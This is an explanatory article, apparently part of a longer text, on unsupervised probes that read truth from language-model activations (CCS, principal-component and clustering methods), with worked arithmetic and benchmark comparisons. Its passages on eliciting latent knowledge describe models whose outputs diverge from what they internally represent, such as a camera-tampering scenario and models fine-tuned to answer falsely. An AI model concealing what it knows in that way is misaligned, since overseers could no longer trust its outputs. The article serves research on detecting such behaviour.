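# Unsupervised probes of language models and whether clustering improves them

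## What a probe is and why one would train it without labels

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and computes with them to produce its output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these internal numbers to detect a property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true. Most probes learn from examples that people have labelled. An unsupervised probe learns from unlabelled examples, so it depends on some regularity in the numbers. The best-known unsupervised probes date from 2022, and researchers hoped they would show whether a model represents the correct answer to a question internally even when its output is wrong. Later work showed that these probes often detect a property other than the intended one. One proposed fix is to sort the data into clusters before fitting the probe.

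### Activations, directions and linear probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

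An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and token. Work on truth usually uses the activation at the last token of the input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token's vector in these models can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can include information from the whole text.

One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry of the vector. A direction is a line in that space. To project an activation onto it, one multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the products to get a single score. There is little reason to expect any one entry to stand for truth or for anything else people have a word for. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's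 behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which can combine all the entries.

A linear probe takes such a weighted sum, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a function called the sigmoid:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. Suppose an activation has only three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1. The sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid turns 1.5 into 0.82. For a second activation, (0.5, 1, 0.2), the sum is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.31. If the weights track truth, the first activation probably came from a true statement and the second probably came from a false one. A real probe does the same arithmetic with thousands of entries.

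Two common measures of a probe's performance are accuracy and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of examples the probe classifies correctly, given a cut-off such as 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it needs no cut-off. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still have low accuracy. For example, if it gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.8 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.6, its AUROC is 1, but its accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is only 50% because it classifies all four statements as true.

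### Probing with labels

Alain and Bengio (2016) developed the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, using networks that classify images. They attached a linear classifier to each of many layers and trained it to predict the image's category, keeping the network itself fixed. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

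A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels did. That fall occurs because a weighted sum can extract the category more easily from deeper layers. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. Both contain the information, but a person can act only on the photograph. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is linearly readable at a certain layer, but not whether the network uses it.

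To train a probe for truth in the same way, one collects statements, has people mark them true or false, records the activations, and adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match the marks. But labels do not guarantee that a probe learns what its makers intended. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on language models in 2023, and that Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes failed in basic ways, for instance on negated statements. A probe that fails on negation has probably learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a related result from Orgad and colleagues, whose probes carried over between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed across very different ones.

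### Why do without labels

The simplest reason to train a probe without labels is that labels can be wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) worry that a model trained to imitate human text may pick up common misconceptions, and that one trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. A probe trained on the same people's judgements could have the same faults.

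Some questions have no labels at all. Varma (2024) argues in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that these tend to be the higher-risk cases, because as systems get stronger, it is easier to measure how well they do a task than to know why they do it the way they do. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, and so could not label.

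The last reason to train without labels is that even accurate labels record what people believe, while the researcher wants to know what the model represents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) write in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for what the model knows, "as opposed to what we think we know". A probe trained on human answers might find a direction that tracks whether an educated person would agree with a statement. That direction and the direction for truth give the same results on every question that people can answer correctly.

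Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this difficulty a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine after the diamond has gone. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering, but the people watching see only the picture. The problem is how to get the system to report what it represents. The obvious approach, training a question-answering component on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, could produce either of two very different components. A "direct translator" converts the system's representation of events into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers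 wherever the person is right, so both fit correctly labelled training data equally well. If the labels contain any human mistakes, the simulator fits better.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalised the problem. They prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such training may still often work, because the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The theorem also does not cover methods that look inside the system, which is part of the appeal of probes. There is some evidence that looking inside can help. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob"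 appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually still recover the correct answer when the model's output was false. However, their best probe was a logistic regression, a linear probe fitted with labels.

One can also fit a probe with labels on easy questions and hope that it carries over to hard ones. Canavan and colleagues fitted a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. No label-free method got above 0.75 when the examples available for fitting were all or nearly all harmless. On the 8B version of the model, the easy-to-hard probe reached only 0.67. The case for using no labels is therefore weaker when good labels exist for a related, easier task. It is strongest when the easy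 and hard tasks may not share the same direction.

Researchers still use labels to test an unsupervised probe. They fit it on questions whose answers they know, without using those answers, and then score it against them. This check would not be available in real use, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

### What takes the place of labels

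An unsupervised method needs a training signal other than labels. Burns and colleagues used the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question. They turn the question "Are cats mammals?" into a contrast pair, the two texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the texts is true, and training doesn't require a label for which one. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a probe that gives the two texts confident and opposite probabilities.

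Simpler methods subtract one activation of the pair from the other. The two texts are nearly identical, so most of what they share, including anything about cats, should cancel. The difference reflects the final word and, if the model represents it, which text is true. After correcting for the final word, one can look for structure in the differences with two standard statistical tools.

One of them is based on variance, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance of scores from their mean. The top principal component of a set of points is the direction along which the variance is greatest. Suppose four contrast pairs have differences at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Every point is 3 away from the mean along the first axis and 1 away along the second, so the variances are 9 and 1. No slanted direction has a variance above 9, so the first axis is the top principal component.

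Clustering, the other tool, groups points by closeness. In the common k-means method, one chooses a number of groups, assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With two groups, the best split of the four points above puts the two with first entry 3 in one group and the two with −3 in the other, which is the same division the principal component gives.

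If the first axis is truth, both tools have answered all four questions without labels, except for settling which group is "yes". If truth is the second axis, and the first reflects something irrelevant such as the style of the question, each group contains one "yes" and one "no" and the accuracy is 50%. One cannot tell from the four points which case holds. If truth has no direction of its own in the activations, neither tool can find it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only where a probe with labels would also have worked, which requires that the model can evaluate a statement and does so when it processes the text.

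### Two questions, and two uses of clustering

The first question about any such probe is whether the direction it finds represents what its makers say it does. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that existing unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature may be the truth of the answer, an irrelevant detail of the prompt, or the opinion of a character in the prompt. The second question is whether clustering helps, which depends on what the clustering is used for.

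Clustering can serve as the probe if one groups the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters and reads one cluster as "yes" and the other as "no". Farquhar and colleagues tested k-means with two clusters this way. Burns and colleagues also describe their principal-component method as a form of clustering, since it splits the pairs at zero along a single direction.

Clustering can also clean the data before anyone fits a probe. Laurito and colleagues proposed a method called Cluster-Norm in 2024, which groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately, so that the features its members share carry less weight. An ordinary probe is then fitted to the result. For this to work, the clusters should match the distracting feature. If half the questions were in capital letters, one would want a cluster of capitals and a cluster of lower case, each with a mixture of "yes"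 and "no". Clustering the pairs by their correct answers, which is ideal when the clusters serve as the probe, would be harmful here because normalising within each group would remove the difference the probe is meant to find. When Canavan and colleagues tried Cluster-Norm on mathematics problems with a misleading opinion added to the prompt, it brought no appreciable gain in accuracy over ordinary normalisation. This result is not evidence about how well clustering works as a probe.

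## Preparing the data: contrast pairs, layers and normalisation

An unsupervised probe depends heavily on the activations it is fitted to, because there are no labels to correct it. Before fitting one, a researcher has to write the contrast pairs, choose the token and layer at which to record activations, and remove the effect of the answer word. Researchers make some of these choices using labels, even when they fit the probe without them.

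### Turning a question into a contrast pair

Besides yes-no questions, contrast pairs work for any task with two answers that cannot both be right. For sentiment, Burns and colleagues put a review into a question, such as 'Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative?', then append "positive" to one copy and "negative" to the other. The text with the first answer is called the positive member of the pair, and the text with the second is called the negative member. These names refer only to the order of the answers, so in some Amazon review prompts the positive member ends in "negative".

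Topic questions take more work because there are usually more than two topics. AG News, a collection of news articles, has four, including sports and business. For each article, Burns and colleagues took the correct topic and a random wrong one and listed them in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. They then made two copies of the question, one ending in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". They did the same for DBpedia, whose entries fall into 14 classes.

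One can also turn a claim into a question. Canavan and colleagues do this for proposed solutions to mathematics problems, pairing "Is [claim] true? Yes" with "Is [claim] true? No".

### Which token to read

Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each text, which usually belongs to the answer. CCS can also work when the answer comes first. In a test on Amazon reviews with the DeBERTa model, they put the sentiment word before the review and still read the last token. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, close to the roughly 94% it reached with the usual prompts on a fine-tuned version of the model.

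Some models, such as T5, have encoder layers that process the input and decoder layers that produce the output. To use the encoder's activations, one has to include the answer in its input along with the question, because otherwise both members of a pair would have identical activations. Burns and colleagues chose between the encoder and decoder mostly by checking which gave the lower training loss for CCS, which doesn't require labels.

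Ending each sentence with a full stop can change what a probe reads from the last token. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared true and false sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." With the full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences, so any difference in its activation must come from the model's processing of the earlier words. Without it, the last tokens are "star" and "planet", which have different vectors even before the first layer. A truth probe should score an AUROC of 0.5 before the first layer, but without the full stop the average over six models was 0.534. Removing the full stop also made truth look more one-dimensional than it was, because the AUROC advantage of a full labelled probe over a single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016.

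Pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" have the same problem, but it is easier to fix. The same two words end every pair and add roughly the same difference each time, so one can subtract the average difference over the dataset. This would not remove the effect of "star" and "planet", which may occur in only one pair.

### Which layer to read

Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, but they also tried every second layer. For T5 and UnifiedQA, a related model trained to answer questions, CCS was more accurate in the middle layers than at the end. The later layers may be more closely tied to what the model is about to output. When they put absurd questions and answers before the real question, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on UnifiedQA's decoder, but not on its encoder.

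*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) also found that the accuracy of CCS varied strongly by layer. At the best layer, it reached 67% on solutions to mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and 53% on judging which of two chatbot responses was better. These figures favour CCS, because finding the best layer requires labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on their unmodified mathematics problems, which also requires labels, but only for one dataset.

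Picking the best of many layers also raises the score by chance. To measure this, Vicidomini searched 29 layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 45 pairs of sentences about common facts. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.938. Vicidomini then randomly swapped which sentence in each pair counted as true and repeated the search 200 times. The best layer's AUROC still averaged 0.588 across these searches, and exceeded about 0.66 in 5% of them. Chance cannot explain the 0.938, but it could easily explain a score of 0.6 on a dataset of this size.

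Using the same relative depth for every model doesn't avoid the search for the best layer either. In the 14 small models that Vicidomini compared, the best layer ranged from about 36% to 63% of the way through.

### Subtracting the answer word

Canavan and colleagues expect the answer word, rather than truth, to account for most of the raw difference between the two members of a pair. Whole-dataset normalisation removes its effect by subtracting a separate mean from each group:

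φ̃ᵢ⁺ = φᵢ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̃ᵢ⁻ = φᵢ⁻ − μ⁻

Here φᵢ⁺ is the activation for the positive member of pair i, and μ⁺ is the average activation over the positive members of all pairs. φᵢ⁻ and μ⁻ are the same quantities for the negative members. The table applies the formula to four pairs with invented activations of two entries each.

| Question | Correct answer | Activation with "Yes" | Activation with "No" | Difference before | Difference after |
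|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (6, 6) | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | (7, 4) | (3, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Are whales fish? | No | (5, 3) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Is 2 + 2 = 5? | No | (6, −1) | (2, −1) | (4, 0) | (0, −2) |

The mean of the "Yes" activations is (6, 3), and the mean of the "No" activations is (2, 1). For the first question, normalisation turns (6, 6) into (0, 3) and (2, 2) into (0, 1), so the difference becomes (0, 2). Before normalisation, no difference has a negative entry, so the sign of an entry cannot separate the answers. After normalisation, the second entry of the difference is positive for both questions whose answer is yes and negative for the other two. The first entry, which reflected only the answer word, is now zero.

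The example works this neatly because half the answers are yes. In an unbalanced set, the means would also contain part of the truth signal.

Burns and colleagues also rescale each group, dividing all its activations by a single number based on their average length. They describe this step as less essential than subtracting the means, and Canavan and colleagues leave it out. A small drawback of rescaling is that if the two groups have different divisors, whatever the members of a pair share no longer cancels exactly.

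Burns and colleagues used about nine prompt templates per dataset, most of them taken or adapted from an existing collection. Using several templates reduces the effect of any one wording. They normalised each template separately because differences between templates can otherwise be larger than the difference between true and false answers. Suppose a second template gives the same four questions in the example raw differences of (10, 4), (10, 4), (10, 0) and (10, 0). The mean difference over both templates is (7, 2). Subtracting it leaves every pair from the first template with −3 in the first entry and every pair from the second with +3, while the second entry, which reflects truth, is only 2 or −2. The top principal component would then separate the templates instead of the answers. Normalising each template separately makes the first entry zero everywhere. Cluster normalisation extends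 this idea to groups that nobody has marked in advance.

### Where labels enter the design

Appending both answers to a yes-no question requires no labels. The topic questions do, because Burns and colleagues needed to know each article's correct topic to include it as one of the two choices. One could avoid this by asking "Is this article about sports?" and appending "Yes" and "No", but with four equally common topics only a quarter of the answers would be yes. Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance the answers in their datasets.

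Matched true and false statements need more human input, because whoever writes "The Sun is a planet" as the false partner of "The Sun is a star" has to know which is correct. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal use a similar design in a variant of CCS. They curated datasets of matched harmful and safe sentences, which required people to judge what counts as harmful.

Vicidomini uses labels to build such pairs, but shows that fitting the direction needs none. The method takes the difference d between the activations of each true sentence and its false partner, then finds the direction v with the largest total of (v·d)² over all pairs. Swapping the two sentences in a pair turns d into −d but leaves the square unchanged, so the method finds the same line whichever sentence in each pair is labelled true. It uses only the fact that the two differ in truth. After the fitting, Vicidomini needs labels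 again to decide which end of the line means "true" and to score the result.

This argument depends on leaving the differences uncentred. Separating the true sentences from the false ones and subtracting each group's mean would remove the average difference between true and false, which is the signal the method is meant to detect.

For questions that nobody can answer, a researcher can still append both answers, but cannot write matched statements as Vicidomini did. Negating each statement would also give opposite truth values without labels. Vicidomini avoided negation because models represent it along its own direction, which would mix with truth in the differences. Inserting "not" also changes the number of tokens, so the two sentences no longer line up.

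### How much the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues fitted CCS on 1, 2, 4 and larger numbers of contrast pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but CCS often did well with only a few, and sometimes with just one. The results varied widely between datasets. The researchers concluded that the direction is relatively easy to find.

This test relied partly on labels, because the template for each model and dataset was the one on which the model's own answers were most accurate. The result for one pair also probably depends on other unlabelled data, because the means used for normalisation presumably came from a larger set. Means computed from a single pair would equal its two activations, so normalisation would reduce both to zero.

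If so little data is enough, the accuracy of CCS may come mostly from the pairs themselves rather than from its special training objective. The results of Burns and colleagues support this. Averaged over five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. CRC-TPC, which takes the top principal component of the differences within pairs, reached 70.1%. Another simple method, which searches for a direction along which the differences form two groups, reached 70.2%. Replacing the CCS objective with either method thus lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Even that gap may have another cause, since CCS can adjust its cut-off between "yes" and "no", while the two simpler methods always cut at zero.

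The principal component is also less different from CCS than it appears. Let X be the score of a positive member along some direction and Y the score of its negative partner. After normalisation, both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. In the table's example, the variance along the first entry is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, because each pair's two scores are identical after normalisation. Along the second entry, it is 6.5 + 2.5 − 5 = 4. Maximising variance therefore rewards roughly what CCS rewards, if the data come in pairs.

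The evidence that the pairs matter is still partly indirect, because all three methods use them. The comparison shows that the choice of method matters little once the pairs exist, but it doesn't measure how far accuracy would fall without them. Even with good pairs there is room for improvement, since a labelled probe on the same normalised activations reached 83.7%, more than 12 points above CCS.

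## Fitting a direction without labels

After normalisation, each question has two activations, φ̃⁺ for the positive member of its contrast pair and φ̃⁻ for the negative member. A fitting method must turn several hundred such pairs into one list of weights that separates the questions by their correct answers. CCS does this by training a probe to give the two members of each pair probabilities that sum to one. Three simpler methods group the differences φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ into two clusters and use the clustering itself as the probe.

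### Contrast-consistent search

CCS uses a linear probe, p = σ(θ·φ̃ + b), with θ for the weights, and treats p as the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities for the two members of a pair. Burns and colleagues choose θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The confidence term is zero when at least one of the probabilities is 0.

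| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the two answers, the loss is small because one answer is clearly favoured and the probabilities add up to nearly 1. With 0.5 and 0.5, the consistency term is zero even though the probe doesn't distinguish between the answers. A probe whose weights are all zero gives this result for every pair, so training on consistency alone could produce such a probe. With 0 and 0, the confidence term is zero because the probe gives neither answer any chance of being true. A probe with a very negative b does this for every pair. Each term penalises the useless solution that the other allows, and their sum approaches zero only when one probability approaches 1 and the other approaches 0.

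The confidence term is slightly flawed because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. If a probe must give every text the same probability, the loss is lowest at 0.4, where it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this downward bias. They replace the term with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 equally good. With this change, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The original term is still used, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, and in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

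To train the probe, Burns and colleagues start from a random weight vector of length 1. They compute the loss on all the training pairs, adjust the weights slightly to lower it, and repeat this 1,000 times, using the standard AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. They run this procedure ten times from different random weights and keep the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels because the loss doesn't use any. For most datasets, they use 1,000 questions, fitting the probe on 60% of them and testing it on the rest.

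The restarts matter because the result can depend heavily on the starting weights. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS from 30 starts on each of nine datasets, using activations from Llama 2 7B. On statements about which country a city is in, every probe reached about 99% accuracy. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90%. Farquhar and colleagues used 50 starts and reported all of them to measure how robust the method is, so their results show a spread that would not be visible from a single selected run.

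### From probabilities to an answer

The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes": p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. They may differ slightly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

p̃ = ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

For 0.9 and 0.2, the average is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. The prediction depends on whether p̃ is above 0.5.

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Because the sigmoid always rises with its input, this happens exactly when θ·(φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻) is above zero. The constant b affects training but cancels out of the prediction. CCS therefore splits the differences at zero, as the simpler single-direction methods do, so an adjustable cut-off cannot explain its small lead in accuracy over them.

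A probe can therefore also answer correctly without separating true texts from false ones. Suppose it gives the "yes" text 0.9 and the "no" text 0.8. Both scores are above 0.5, so each text would count as true on its own, but p̃ is 0.55, so the prediction is still "yes". Fry and colleagues plotted the activations of a small T5 model on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about text passages, and found that the line where CCS outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

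They also advise against treating CCS's outputs as probabilities. For UnifiedQA on BoolQ, the outputs appeared much more confident on the encoder's activations than on the decoder's, but accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. (UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, which may help explain the decoder's accuracy.) A confident CCS output is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

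### Clustering the differences

Burns and colleagues call their simpler approach contrastive representation clustering, or CRC. It takes the normalised difference for each question and looks for two groups among these differences.

CRC-TPC projects each difference onto the top principal component and puts positive scores in one group and negative scores in the other. In the earlier example about cats, Paris, whales and 2 + 2, this splits the questions correctly. The method needs no random starting weights, so the same data always give the same line.

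A drawback of CRC-TPC is that variance depends on scale. One could double the activations along some direction and halve the weights with which later layers read it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The variance along that direction would nevertheless be four times as large. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried bimodal salience search (BSS), which looks for a direction along which the scores have two peaks. It minimises the following ratio:

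loss = (variance of the negative scores + variance of the other scores) / variance of all scores

Suppose four pairs score −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 along one direction, and −6, −1, 1 and 6 along another. The first direction has a total variance of 1.01 and a BSS loss of about 0.02. The second has a total variance of 18.5 and a BSS loss of about 0.68, so CRC-TPC would rank the second direction higher and BSS would rank the first higher. Doubling every score along a direction would quadruple all three variances and leave the BSS loss unchanged.

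The best BSS direction has no simple formula, unlike the top principal component, so Burns and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, rescaling the weights to length 1 after every step. They run 20 searches of 20 passes each and keep the direction with the lowest loss.

Two-cluster k-means groups the differences by the distances between them instead of by their scores along one direction. Farquhar and colleagues start it from random centres. The resulting classifier is still linear, because its boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the two centres and perpendicular to the line joining them. The direction of that line plays the role of θ. The normalised differences average to zero, so the boundary passes through zero if the clusters are equal in size, but it may not if they are unequal.

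Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and CRC-TPC, which they call PCA, performed similarly in all their experiments. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, both methods varied less between random seeds than CCS did. With ordinary prompts, they generally matched or exceeded CCS's accuracy across the layers tested.

### The variance identity

CCS and CRC-TPC have different motivations, but Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show algebraically why they often favour the same directions. They start from the variance of X − Y, which CRC-TPC maximises, where X and Y are again the scores of a pair's positive and negative members along some direction. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so:

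Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

Normalisation makes the last term zero, and expanding the first gives the earlier formula, E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]. Laurito and colleagues call E[X²] + E[Y²] the confidence part and −2E[XY] the consistency part. The sigmoid turns scores far from zero into probabilities near 0 or 1. When b is zero, it also turns scores of opposite sign into one probability above 0.5 and one below. A direction for which both parts are large therefore has high variance and, usually, a low CCS loss.

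However, CRC-TPC maximises only the total, so a large confidence part can outweigh a negative consistency part. The table compares two invented directions, each scored on two pairs.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (X, Y) of the two pairs | (9, 2) and (−9, −2) | (3, −3) and (−3, 3) |
| Confidence part | 85 | 18 |
| Consistency part | −36 | 18 |
| Variance of X − Y | 49 | 36 |
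| Average CCS loss, with b = 0 | 1.16 | 0.002 |

Along direction A, both members of a pair fall on the same side of zero, so A mostly reflects something about the question rather than the answer. CRC-TPC would still select A over B because A has higher variance. CCS would select B because its loss is much lower. CCS could lower A's loss by shrinking the weights, but that would move all the probabilities towards 0.5, where the loss is still 0.25.

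Given this identity, the two methods should give similar results when the feature that distinguishes the members of a pair also has the highest variance. They can give different results when a feature common to both members varies much more and normalisation and subtraction don't fully remove it.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested the methods on six models and ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and reading comprehension. The baseline was zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated the baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer made up half the predictions. Calibration raised its mean accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and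 prompts.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| CRC-TPC | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| BSS | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

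The means exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. Over the other five models, CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than calibrated prompting, with most of the gain coming from T5 and GPT-J, but it was 2 points worse on RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

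The differences among the unsupervised methods are much smaller. Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of an average accuracy is at most about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap between CCS and the clustering methods is weak evidence that CCS is better. The exception is T0, where CRC-TPC scored more than 12 points below CCS, while BSS scored slightly above it.

Two further results made CCS look promising at the time. When Burns and colleagues fitted it on Amazon reviews and tested it on other datasets, its average accuracy was 71.8%, slightly higher than when they fitted and tested it on the same dataset. This suggested that the probe had found something more general than the sentiment of a review. They also added the prefix of absurd questions and answers mentioned earlier to try to make the model's own answers worse. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from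 80.4% to 70.9%, but that of CCS on the encoder's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It is unclear what the prefix did, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The experiment shows that CCS can be more robust than prompting to an odd context, but not that the model was hiding a correct answer.

These figures come from early research on models that are small by current standards, such as GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The scores also look less impressive next to those of untrained probes with random weights, which the table omits. Fry and colleagues tested such probes on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, UnifiedQA's decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The random probes averaged 63.9% and a probe trained on labels averaged 86.7%. CCS averaged 71.1%, about a third of the way from the first to the second. On GPT-Neo, CCS scored 55.1%, slightly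 below the random probes' 56.0%.

In the same comparison, the top principal component averaged 73.1%, 2 points more than CCS. But neither method is reliably better across models. The principal component led by almost 9 points on DeBERTa, and CCS led by almost 8 on UnifiedQA's decoder.

### Do CCS and CRC-TPC find the same thing?

Two methods can have similar accuracy while making different mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer. They compared this with the agreement expected from independent methods with the same accuracies. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time should both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. The actual agreement was higher than expected in every case they examined.

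Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition, which CRC-TPC does not impose, probably contributes little to CCS. But their benchmark is easy to exceed, because some questions are harder than others for any method, and shared mistakes on those questions would raise agreement even between methods that work quite differently.

Fry and colleagues compared the weights instead of the answers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between different runs of CCS was 0.78. The top principal component's similarity to CCS was only 0.17, but still well above the 0.02 for random weights.

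Two probes can have very different weights and still give mostly the same answers. For example, if the second entry of every difference is zero, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) produce identical scores for each pair, even though their cosine similarity is only about 0.2. Real activations vary little along many directions, so a probe's weights along those directions can differ a lot without changing its answers. Together, the two results suggest that CCS and CRC-TPC often classify questions the same way using noticeably different weights.

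Sometimes they don't even classify questions alike. Schouten and Bloem tested both on the activation at the answer word and on the activation at the full stop after it. At the answer word, the two methods were almost equally accurate on most datasets. At the full stop, CRC-TPC fell close to chance on three of the nine:

| Dataset, read at the full stop | CCS, median of 30 starts | CRC-TPC | Best lower-ranked component |
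|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% (second) |

The correct answer was readable in each case, but along a component with less variance than the top one. Schouten and Bloem think that the top component had a high overall variance, as direction A does in the invented example. These cases are the clearest evidence that the consistency term can matter. CRC-TPC's accuracy also depends on where one reads the activation, since it reached 94% to 100% on the same three datasets at the answer word.

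### Which group is "yes"?

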